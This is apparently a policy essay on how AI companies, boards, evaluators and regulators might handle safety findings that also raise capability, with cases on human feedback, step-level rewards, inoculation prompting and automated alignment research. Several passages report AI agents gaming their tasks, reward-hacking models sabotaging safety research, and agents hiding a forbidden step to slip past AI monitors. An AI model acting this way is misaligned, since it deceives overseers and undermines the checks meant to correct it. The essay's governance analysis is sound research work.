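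Trustees may also lack the technical knowledge to judge such a finding. Mowshowitz describes the LTBT as a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and none of its four trustees is known for work in machine learning. A trustee who hears "20% less compute" might well think of lower electricity bills and miss that the saving could be used to make models more capable.

The SSC is better placed. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned that automated AI research could soon cause a very rapid acceleration, because better training methods increase the number and quality of the AI researchers looking for further improvements. A director who thinks this way would see why a finding by AI agents with a multiplier of 1.25 deserves attention. He also wrote that OpenAI, like the rest of the industry, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI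 to an acceptable level, so the committee has at least one member willing to disagree with management in public.

But directors can understand a finding's value and still not show restraint. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan in its listing documents is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Directors who have agreed to that plan would probably see the invented method as a success.

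### A threshold for sending findings to the board

A company could spare its directors the routine findings by referring only those above a set compute multiplier. The safety team would send the SSC, or a similar committee, a short note on the method. This is milder than requiring a board vote, because the company could go ahead unless the committee objected within, say, two weeks.

The number of referrals depends on the threshold. If a year's efficiency improvements multiply to 4, as Amodei guessed for early 2025, the number n of them that can each reach a threshold t is at most

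n = ln 4 / ln t.

For a threshold of 1.2, that is ln 4 / ln 1.2 ≈ 7.6, so at most seven a year. If progress were twice as fast, a year's improvement would be a factor of 16 instead of 4, and the limit would double.

| Threshold | Most referrals a year at a 4-fold pace | Most referrals a year at a 16-fold pace | Invented method (1.25) referred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 14 | 29 | Yes |
| 1.2 | 7 | 15 | Yes |
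| 1.5 | 3 | 6 | No |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | No |

These limits cover every improvement the company adopts, only some of which would come from safety research. They leave out methods that look good in small experiments and then fail, so the real number of notes could be higher. Even so, a committee could read one or two a month. A low threshold therefore seems unlikely to overwhelm the directors, while a threshold of 2 would keep them from seeing the invented method and nearly everything like it.

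If the threshold were 1.2, the safety team would report its multiplier of 1.25 to the committee. The company could still use the fix for test-gaming immediately, provided it spent only $800 million on the run and built a model no more capable than planned. The committee would decide only whether the company could spend the other $200 million on making the model more capable. Boards routinely make spending decisions like this, and directors need much less technical knowledge to make this one than to judge the algorithm. They would want to know what the larger model might be able to do and whether the planned safeguards would still be adequate.

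A team could avoid a referral by reporting the method as two smaller changes, each with a multiplier of about 1.12, since 1.12 × 1.12 ≈ 1.25. It could also pick the experiment with the smallest saving. The company could deal with the second trick by applying the threshold to the highest multiplier in any of the team's experiments rather than to the average.

A running total would deal with the first problem. The company would multiply the capability gains from all the safety findings it had adopted since the last referral, and go to the committee when the result reached 2. Three findings of 1.25 give 1.95, so a fourth would trigger a referral, at 2.44. Dividing a finding into smaller ones would not change the total. But three such findings would go into products before the directors heard of any. A company could use both rules, with a threshold of 1.2 for single findings and the running total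 for smaller ones.

Either rule needs someone to keep the list. If that person works for the executives, the directors still depend on management for information. The SSC could avoid this by hiring its own researcher to keep the list, with access to the experiment logs. The California memorandum already entitles the Foundation to ask for both the staff and the access.

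## The case for giving outside bodies a say

A researcher who kept the list of findings for OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would still work for OpenAI. Supporters of outside review want the decision to involve someone who loses nothing if the company grows more slowly. That person's job would be to consider the harm to people outside the company. They would not need to understand the new method better than the safety team does, or the business better than the executives do.

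### Who gains and who bears the risk

Nearly everyone inside an AI company gains from its success, but if faster progress goes badly, most of the harm falls on people outside it. Amodei (2026) worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet and potentially do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Suppose that spending the $200 million saving on a more capable model raises the chance of a $300 billion accident by some small probability p. Suppose also that the company would bear a tenth of the damage, or $30 billion, through lawsuits and lost business. A company that counted only its own money would go ahead as long as

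p < $200 million / $30 billion ≈ 0.67%.

But the expected damage to everyone exceeds the saving as soon as

p > $200 million / $300 billion ≈ 0.067%.

When p is between about 1 in 1,500 and 1 in 150, the company profits from a decision whose expected damage is larger than the saving. Nobody can estimate p for a single training method. The calculation also leaves out the benefits of better models, such as new medical treatments, which, like the damage, go mostly to outsiders. If those benefits are large enough, a company could harm the public by withholding a method from product training. The argument therefore supports an outsider who weighs the harms and the benefits, not one whose job is to refuse.

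Outsiders also have trouble knowing what to object to. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). He gave this as a reason to let evaluators into the company.

### A proposal for someone who can say no

In *Who Can Say No?* (October 2026), Rikard Rosenbacke and three co-authors set out a plan for outside control. They define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and stop or limit the action in time to change the outcome. Those people must also answer for failing to act. Warning, auditing and recommending don't count as control.

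The definition separates technical control, which is whether anyone can stop a system, from institutional control, which is whether someone has the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it. The invented method raises almost no technical problem, since an engineer can leave a few lines out of the training code. Whether anyone could decide to leave them out depends only on institutional control.

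The plan has three parts, starting with a named owner for every consequential decision. Before acting, the company would write down who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still undo it. The owner must be a person, not a committee, and the challenger's pay must not depend on the decision going through. Someone outside the company's chain of command would read the full record, and the public would get a summary. The record is supposed to cover choices made long before a release, so an executive who put the invented method into the next training run would probably have to sign for that decision.

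The second part is a supervisor, a team inside each company with the same access as employees, its own funding and the power to halt certain actions. A concern would go to a named senior person, then to the board, then to a new independent body, with a time limit at each step. Someone who does not report to the chief executive could ultimately stop the company from starting a training run above a set amount of compute, releasing a model above a set level of capability, or letting autonomous agents work outside a closed environment.

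Adopting a new training method is not on that list, and the method could even help the company avoid the supervisor. Suppose the supervisor can stop any training run that uses more than $900 million of compute. The planned model needs $1 billion of compute under the old method, so the supervisor could stop the run. Under the new method, the same model needs only $800 million and falls below the threshold. To cover the same models as before, the threshold would have to drop to $720 million (900 × 0.8), and drop again after every later gain in efficiency. A supervisor therefore needs to know about the findings to set the threshold properly.

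### Time to build and time to check

The remaining part of the plan is to publish two numbers for each generation of models. The first, time to build, is how long it takes from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The second, time to check, is how long an independent team with full access needs to finish a review, having decided in advance what the review will cover.

The invented method would change the comparison. Assume that training takes up all the time to build, that it takes 12 weeks under the old method, and that one team needs 8 weeks to review each generation. If the company keeps the same chips and builds models no more capable than planned, each finding like the invented one cuts the training time by 20%:

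| Such findings in use | Weeks to build | Weeks to check | Reviewers fall further behind with each generation by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 8 | – |
| 1 | 9.6 | 8 | – |
| 2 | 7.7 | 8 | 0.3 weeks |
| 3 | 6.1 | 8 | 1.9 weeks |
| 5 | 3.9 | 8 | 4.1 weeks |

If the company instead spent the savings on larger models, the time to build would stay at 12 weeks, but the reviewers would probably need longer because each model would be more capable. Either way, anyone who saw the numbers could tell that something had changed without learning the method.

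*Who Can Say No?* treats the comparison only as a warning sign, because checking doesn't in principle have to be faster than training. Each company would also publish a rule in advance stating what reviewers must finish before it takes the next major step. For now, the plan asks companies only to publish this rule, the two numbers, the decision records and who holds which powers. The supervisor would get the power to stop things later, through contracts that take effect once enough companies have signed, so that none has to slow down alone.

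Rosenbacke and his co-authors admit that a company could withdraw from such a contract when a stop became expensive, and that lasting oversight would need a law. They support the plan largely with governance theory and fifty analogies, from football referees to coin testing, which they call illustrations, not proof. Three of the four also work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in the idea.

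### Evaluators with an employee's access

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) described the access as permanent. Altman then committed OpenAI to the same step, according to *Who Can Say No?*.

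Anthropic's arrangement is the better documented of the two. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, which had already reviewed several of the company's Risk Reports, was starting to receive this access. Six METR employees got company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

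METR's staff could come across the invented method in an experiment log or a conversation, but they could also miss it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes their study of how fast Anthropic's research was moving. About two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and examined data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They put the pace at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. At the early-2025 pace, one finding with a multiplier of 1.25 speeds up a year's progress by about a sixth. That is too little to stand out in such an uncertain estimate, so somebody would have to tell METR about the method.

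If METR did hear of such a finding, it could object in public, as it has over Anthropic's claims about automated research. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on the subject, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with too small a sample. The public version of Anthropic's August report put the speed-up at less than a factor of 2, but in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company conceded that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public learned of the difference because an outsider had read both versions. Still, both reviews came after the models existed, and neither gave METR any power over what Anthropic trained next.

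The more valuable the evidence is to rivals, the less METR can publish. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would escape control. The companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. But Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in the autumn study of research speed. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. So if Anthropic adopted an important method against METR's advice, METR could probably tell the public without saying what the method was.

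### The White House accord and a planned standards body

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI company, xAI, signed a safety accord with President Trump. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that they promised internal controls to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of their models, outside evaluation, and a board committee to review progress. Trump called the promises "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing them.

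In December the companies agreed to a set of dates, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to have had an independent board committee meet to review compliance. None of these dates is a deadline for the auditors to complete any work.

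An auditor might see the invented method as one of the company's controls, because it stops models from cheating. An audit of safety controls would not cover the saving unless the company included it. The company could do this in the standards due in January, for instance by requiring staff to register every safety finding with a multiplier above 1.2. The auditor could then check that the register was complete. The auditor still could not tell the company what to do with a registered finding, but the board committee could raise the matter with the full board.

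Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own standards body, which they hope to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body could write a rule for all training methods that improve both safety and capability, though it would not normally hear about a single company's method. A shared rule would ease the executives' main worry, that a company showing restraint falls behind. If all three had to register their findings and wait two weeks before using them for extra capability, none would lose ground to the other two. But the companies would be writing the rule for themselves, and they could set the threshold at a multiplier of 2, which would exempt nearly every finding.

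### California's reports and whistleblowers

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send the state summaries of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. If a developer has not assessed a risk, the summaries will not cover it. They are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and reports to the state.

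The act ties catastrophic risk to particular kinds of incident, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Faster progress may make all of these more likely, but it is not one of them. The state would therefore learn of the invented method only if the company mentioned it when assessing the agents that found it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, such as a missing report or a breach of the company's own framework. That maximum is 0.5% of the $200 million saving, and adopting the method breaks none of these rules.

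*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence while letting the government verify their claims. It calls the law a first step and lists what California still has to do, including preparing for AI that fully automates AI research. AI agents that find cheaper ways to train other models are an early case of that problem, and the state has no routine way to hear about them.

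Staff could tell the state themselves. SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous channel for employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief officers and directors every quarter. Those employees probably include a team that works on stopping models from cheating, but may not include an engineer who notices the saving while preparing the next training run. A researcher who only objected to using a cheaper method would have little to report, but would have a better case if the company had found a risk in its own assessment and concealed it when writing its summary.

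### Research under the EU's AI Act

European officials are more likely than Californian ones to receive a description of the method. The EU's AI Act imposes special duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which by default include any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers must document how they trained each model, why they made the main design choices and how much compute they used, and the European Commission can ask to see this documentation. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Its safety chapter commits them to giving the Commission's AI Office a report on each systemic-risk model, including a general account of the training method.

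Both documents describe a model that the company has already trained or is about to release. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers anything earlier. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but it also requires developers to assess systemic risks that may stem from development. On a narrow reading, a company owes the Commission nothing for work before release. On a broader reading, the exemption cannot cover all of that work, because the duty to assess risks from development would then have almost no purpose.

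The Commission's guidelines are closer to the broader reading. They count a model's life from the start of its large pre-training run, so later work on that model is covered even before release. The safety team's small experiments would probably be exempt under either reading. The company's first large run with the invented method would be covered under the broader reading if the company meant to sell the model in Europe. It is harder to classify a model that the company never sells and uses only to search for more such methods.

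Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 American and European legal texts and found that "deploy" could usually mean more than public or commercial release. Some existing laws could therefore cover the agents in the example, but a training method would still not count as a deployed system.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to restrict a model's sale in Europe, order its withdrawal, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But these powers apply to models, so even if the Commission kept a model off the European market because of its risks, the company could go on using the method that made it more capable.

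### Warning without the power to stop

The evaluators at Anthropic and the auditors under the accord can only warn, and critics conclude that a company will listen to them only when it suits the company. One reply is that an executive who expects METR to report publicly that the company ignored its advice has a reason to follow it, or at least to prepare a good answer. But this pressure works best when METR can explain what it objected to, and a company would almost certainly redact the details of a valuable training method.

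A supervisor with the power to stop something may not use it either. *Who Can Say No?* describes how the Swiss financial supervisor had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had worried about the bank for years. It never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. A supervisor at an AI company would find it especially hard to justify stopping a method that makes models safer, though limiting what the company did with the saving would be easier.

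Anthropic's leaders have asked for laws that would give outsiders more authority. The Decoder reports that Amodei called for mandatory outside testing in four areas, including automated AI research, and for a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models as aviation regulators ground aircraft. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would have each developer engage at least one independent evaluator to publish a review of its tests and risk reports. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also proposed embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves AI. If all of this were in force, an evaluator would be more likely to learn of the invented method, and a speed limit might delay work by the agents that found it, but none of these proposals would give anyone outside the company the right to decide what happens to the method.

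### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

An evaluator who depends on the company for money has a reason to please it. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objects that the White House accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that helped design its controls, agree on a narrow scope and publish a favourable report. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter standards, but the accord does leave these points undefined. An auditor with a narrow scope would not have to look at safety findings.

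Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. METR took no payment for its autumn study, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's partnership with the consultancy Accenture is harder to reconcile with this principle. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and Accenture's business includes helping customers deploy AI. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

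*Who Can Say No?* proposes that the companies pay into a common fund run by an independent body. Reviewers would then depend less on any one company, though their money would still come from the industry as a whole. People would also keep moving between the companies and the bodies that review them, because few people can judge a finding like the invented one and AI companies want to hire most of them. Of the contributors and advisers to *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic, one OpenAI and one the California office that receives the companies' summaries.

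### Leaks and competition law

Telling outsiders about the method makes a leak more likely. If each person is 99% likely to keep the secret, adding six evaluators to the safety team's five members lowers the chance of no leak from 95% to about 90% (0.99^11). The added risk matters while only the team knows about the method, but six more people make little difference once 200 employees know. Companies therefore have a good reason to limit how many evaluators hear of a new finding, but a weak reason to tell none of them after half the research staff has started using it.

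Sharing information between companies may also be illegal. American and European competition law forbids many agreements between rivals that restrict competition. If three companies agreed not to use a cheaper training method until reviewers had cleared it, customers could complain that they had conspired to keep costs high. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination on the pace of AI were legally challenging and would need government support. A company that shows its method to an evaluator has made no agreement with a rival, so this objection applies much less to evaluators than to the planned standards body.

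Executives often argue that withholding a method is pointless because rivals will soon have it. Nobody inside a single company can check this, but an evaluator who works at several could. METR has worked inside four companies, and with enough access it could know whether the argument was true of the invented method. But telling one company that a competitor already had the method would give away the competitor's secret. METR could do this safely only if both companies had agreed to such answers beforehand, and they would need legal advice before agreeing.

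### Whether review would be too slow

The number of findings is manageable for outside reviewers, though a company might also refuse review because its research moves too quickly. At the pace Amodei described for early 2025, at most seven improvements a year could each have a multiplier of 1.2 or more. If two evaluators spent two weeks on each, that would take 28 person-weeks a year, about as much work as METR put into its autumn study. At twice the pace, the maximum of 15 findings would take 60 person-weeks, slightly more than one full-time job.

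The delay to any single finding is a separate problem, and Anthropic has already accepted a delay of similar length. It will wait 14 days before it lets a new frontier model work on improving the next one, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, while Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. The invented method is worth about 59 days of progress at the early-2025 pace. A 14-day wait before using it would lose at most a quarter of that gain, and a 60-day wait would lose all of it.

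The company could fix test-gaming without waiting for the evaluators. As with a referral to a board committee, the evaluators could review only how the company uses the saving, and spend their two weeks assessing whether its safeguards would be good enough for the larger model.

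## Whether anyone recognises the capability value in time to decide

In the hypothetical case, an evaluator can spend two weeks on the method, and a board committee can vote on it, only because the safety team has already measured the 20% saving. Real findings seldom come with such a measurement. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published safety methods, or used them to train products, before anyone could say how much capability the methods would add.

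### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise a score, but for many tasks nobody can write down a suitable one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a robot learning to scramble an egg. If its designers choose a crude formula, the robot may score well without doing what they wanted. The researchers attributed worries about misaligned AI partly to this difficulty, and proposed having people compare behaviours instead of writing a formula.

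In their method, a person watches two clips of the system at work, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to give each moment points so that the totals predict these choices. If the clips total R1 and R2 points, the estimated chance that the person prefers the first clip is

e^R1 / (e^R1 + e^R2).

If the predicted points for two clips total 2 and 1, the predicted chance that a person will prefer the first is about 73%. Meanwhile, the system trains to earn as many predicted points as it can, which produces new clips for people to compare. People had to judge less than 1% of the system's behaviour, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

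The researchers saw from the start that the method was useful for more than safety. They wrote in their introduction that overcoming the lack of good scores "would greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL". But they couldn't know how large the benefit would be or where it would appear. They had tested the method on Atari games and simulated robots, and Christiano later recalled that a prototype with language models in mid-2017 had not looked promising enough to scale up. Neither OpenAI nor DeepMind could have kept the method to itself, because the team came from both companies.

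Almost five years passed before Ouyang, Wu and colleagues on OpenAI's alignment team measured the benefit for language models, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors wrote example answers to requests that came mostly from OpenAI's customers, and ranked models' answers. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, then trained GPT-3 to score well on it.

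The contractors preferred the result, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 about 85% of the time when both models had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They still preferred it 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. On tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

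Someone looking only at standard tests would have missed most of this. Training on human feedback lowered the models' scores on several public language benchmarks, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues called an "alignment tax". They greatly reduced the loss by mixing in some of the models' original training.

If OpenAI had had a rule at the time that sent every safety finding with a compute multiplier above 1.2 to the board, this finding would not have qualified, because its multiplier on those benchmarks would have been below 1. Judged by the contractors' preferences, a company could have matched GPT-3 with less than a hundredth of the parameters. Neither comparison gives a true compute multiplier, since following instructions well is only part of what makes a model capable. But a threshold is only as reliable as the test used to apply it, and in this case the usual tests wrongly indicated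 a loss of capability.

By the time these results came out, OpenAI was already using the approach in its products. Much of the training data came from customers trying earlier versions of InstructGPT that OpenAI had trained only on example answers. Christiano also describes no moment of decision in his account of how human feedback reached products. His team refined the method until it seemed ready for production, and some of its members started applying it. No public record shows an executive or a director considering whether the gain in capability was a reason to hold back.

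### What Christiano thought of it afterwards

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained with human feedback, in November 2022. UBS analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. *On closed-door AI safety research* gives human feedback as its example of work that is hard to classify as safety or capability research, and points to Christiano's 2023 review of its effects.

Christiano defended the work, arguing that researchers have to get simple alignment methods working before they can study where those methods fail. He also thought that human feedback had added little to revenue so far, because training on example answers worked nearly as well, and that other people would have developed it anyway. He added that holding it back might have been harmful, because people would have gone on underestimating what AI systems could do and progress would then have come more abruptly.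 He guessed "wildly" that his work on human feedback and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

One critic replied that human feedback was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The critic said ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft, and estimated that the race had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities. The critic also recalled, without being certain, that Christiano had once thought such a large effect unlikely, because capability researchers would already have been working on human feedback if it had been what commercial products lacked.

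Christiano answered that OpenAI had also improved the underlying model, and that a simple chat interface open to everyone mattered more than the training method. Direct comparisons he had seen between a model trained with human feedback and its predecessor suggested a real but modest difference. He later estimated that ChatGPT's release sped up the arrival of powerful AI by one to four weeks.

Christiano is probably right that other people would have found the method, since comparing two outputs is not an obscure idea. But the argument the critic attributed to him is a poor basis for deciding what to do with a new finding. Capability researchers may be ignoring a safety method because they haven't looked at it or it doesn't work yet on their current models.

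The disagreement also shows a limit on what any of the four groups could have done. In 2023, two well-informed people with the product in front of them still could not agree on how much the method had mattered. In 2017, a board or an outside evaluator would have had to guess how much it would matter from a demonstration of a simulated backflip.

### Rewarding each step of the reasoning

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), which OpenAI published in May 2023, reported both a safety finding and the capability gain that came with it. The paper studied models that solve mathematics problems by writing out their reasoning. Developers usually train a reward model for such work using only whether each final answer is right. When a solution reaches the right answer through bad reasoning, the reward model learns to score that reasoning highly.

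Lightman and colleagues had people label each step of a solution as good, bad or neutral, up to the first mistake. They collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. To make the most of the labellers' time, they mainly chose solutions with wrong answers that the current reward model had rated highly. The finished reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. If it gives each of ten steps a 95% chance of being correct, the solution scores 0.95^10, or about 0.60.

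They tested the reward models by having a version of GPT-4 write many solutions to each problem and letting the reward model pick one. The model trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 problems from a benchmark called MATH. The team also used recent exams, which GPT-4 could not have seen in its original training. The table gives the percentage of exam problems solved when each method chose among 100 attempts:

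| Exam | Most common answer | Reward model trained on final answers | Reward model trained on steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 80.0 | 68.9 | 86.7 |
| AP Chemistry | 71.7 | 68.9 | 80.0 |
| AP Physics | 82.2 | 77.8 | 86.7 |
| AMC 10/12 (school competitions) | 32.8 | 49.1 | 53.2 |
| All | 61.3 | 63.8 | 72.9 |

The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, so the comparison was not quite fair. But rewarding steps also did better in smaller experiments where the team trained both kinds of model on the same solutions.

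Lightman and colleagues presented the method as alignment work. It rewards a model for reasoning that people endorse, whereas rewarding only the final answer may teach a model to use any reasoning that produces the right answer. They wrote that the method had a "negative alignment tax", meaning developers would gain performance by choosing the safer option. They hoped this would lead more developers to adopt it, and released all the labels to make that easier.

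OpenAI's researchers treated the capability gain as a reason to publish, whereas Conjecture, under its policy, would have presumed such a method to be an infohazard.

OpenAI has not said who approved the release. Ilya Sutskever, a co-author, was on the board at the time, so at least one director knew about the finding without anyone having to escalate it.

But Sutskever could not have known its full value. The team had only shown that the reward model was good at choosing between finished solutions. They deliberately did not use it to train the model that wrote the solutions, though they called such training a natural next step. That use mattered most for product training, and OpenAI released the labels before publishing any test of it.

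### What became of step-by-step rewards

OpenAI said it used large-scale reinforcement learning to train o1, its first reasoning model, to think through problems. It has not disclosed whether that training rewarded individual steps. Some outsiders suspected a link between such rewards and Q*, the project that led to o1, but no public document confirms one.

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave more detail about its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. DeepSeek had trained R1 mainly with rewards for correct final answers, and had tried step-by-step reward models without much success.

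Other researchers kept working on the idea. Labels from people are expensive, so *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) tries to produce labels automatically. *VeriGate* (2026) describes a more awkward problem, which is that a model trained directly against a step-by-step reward model can learn to exploit the reward model's quirks instead of reasoning better. This is reward hacking again, in a method that OpenAI's researchers had recommended partly because it seemed safer. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tries to avoid it by having a program check each step against fixed rules.

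Much of the benefit may also be available without labelling steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a model rewarded only for correctly judging whether a whole solution was right also became better at checking individual steps.

A committee deciding in 2023 whether to keep the method secret might therefore have withheld something the field could largely do without, or released an important ingredient of reasoning models because it seemed harmless. Outsiders still can't tell how much the method mattered, because they would need to know how OpenAI trained o1 and its successors.

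### Inoculation prompting

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train a model on flawed examples while limiting the bad habits it learns from them. If some examples contain code that passes the supplied tests but fails on anything else, the researchers change the request in those examples to ask explicitly for code that passes only those tests. The model then learns to cheat when asked, and is less likely to cheat on ordinary requests. The more strongly a request brought out the bad behaviour before training, the better it worked as an inoculation, which gave the researchers a quick way to choose between wordings.

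In November 2025 Anthropic reported testing the technique in its own training environments for coding. Models that learned to hack their rewards also began to misbehave in other ways, such as trying to sabotage safety research. When Anthropic added a line to the instructions saying such hacking was acceptable, this wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%, even though the models kept hacking. Anthropic said it had started using the technique to train Claude.

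This documents the use in product training but not who approved it. The value to capability is harder to determine. Wichers and colleagues started from the problem that better supervision of training can be expensive or infeasible. A company that no longer has to repair every flawed test before training on it could use more tasks sooner. It would notice fewer delays but might never think to express that gain as a compute multiplier.

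Withholding the method would have achieved little, because another team, Tan and colleagues, studied the same technique in 2025.

Researchers found a weakness in the method only after Anthropic had adopted it. *Conditional misalignment*, published in April 2026, describes eight copies of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code with an instruction telling the model that it was a malicious, evil assistant. The copies later misbehaved under several other instructions, including a harmless one. In June, *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) warned that repeating the training instruction, or a close paraphrase, can bring the bad behaviour back. These results come from models deliberately trained on harmful material, so they do not show that Claude has this fault. But a company deciding in November 2025 would have known less about the method's risks than about its benefits.

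*On closed-door AI safety research* cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. About six months passed between the paper on inoculation prompting and the first of these warnings, so an embargo of that length might have given a company time to find the weakness, provided somebody was looking for it. Six months would have been far too short to measure the value of learning from human feedback, which took almost five years.

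### When AI agents do the safety research

People developed all three methods over months or years. AI agents now produce candidate methods within hours, and Anthropic has published several studies of agents doing safety research. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) presents an agent that fixes safety failures in language models with little human involvement.

A month later, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) described an experiment in which a weak model teaches a stronger one, much as people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The aim is for the stronger model to perform as well as it would with perfect teaching. Two researchers spent a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap to that level. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then raised that to 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

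A method that gets better performance out of poor teaching could improve capability as well as safety. When Anthropic tried the most effective method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. It had tested only one idea with a simple measure, so the method may yet prove useful. But a committee deciding what to do with the 97% result would have been debating a gain that did not carry over. The invented team can't yet tell whether its 20% saving will carry over either, because it measured the saving on small experimental models.

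The agents also cheated. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it had the strong model give that answer and ignore its teacher. Anthropic caught such tricks and concluded that people would have to inspect both the results and methods of automated researchers.

### Who reviews the agents' work

By August the agents were producing more than people could inspect in that way. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten kinds of failure to fix, with five agents working on each in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed 1,660 methods, including 44 against reward hacking, the fault in the invented example. The best of those 44 closed 96% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score.

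For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea for the same tests. Anthropic reported that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the researchers closed 20%. The researchers could not test and improve their ideas as the agents could, so the comparison favours the agents.

AI models did most of the reviewing. Before each training run, a copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read the agent's code to check that it did not use test data or copy answers from a stronger model. A second AI monitor compared the code with a short paper the agent had to write about its method, so that a person could follow the work later. Chen and colleagues also had the agents' activity monitored for cheating and excluded 2.4% of the records they examined. Some agents had hidden a forbidden step to get past the automated review.

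This system could easily miss the capability value of a method. An automated check on three general tests disqualifies any method that makes the model clearly worse, but doesn't flag one that makes it clearly better. Every method also gets the same training budget, about half an hour on one chip. If a method needed 20% less compute to reach the same capability, the saving would appear, at most, as a slightly higher score. Somebody would have to suspect a saving and run another experiment to measure it.

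Researchers did notice one possible saving. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 design the alignment training for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 training examples, the early version scored close to the released model on the ten failures. Published methods for open models use hundreds or thousands of times as much data at this stage. The researchers caution that they measured only those ten failures. If the result holds more widely, it is a safety finding that also makes training cheaper, and they published it as one result among several.

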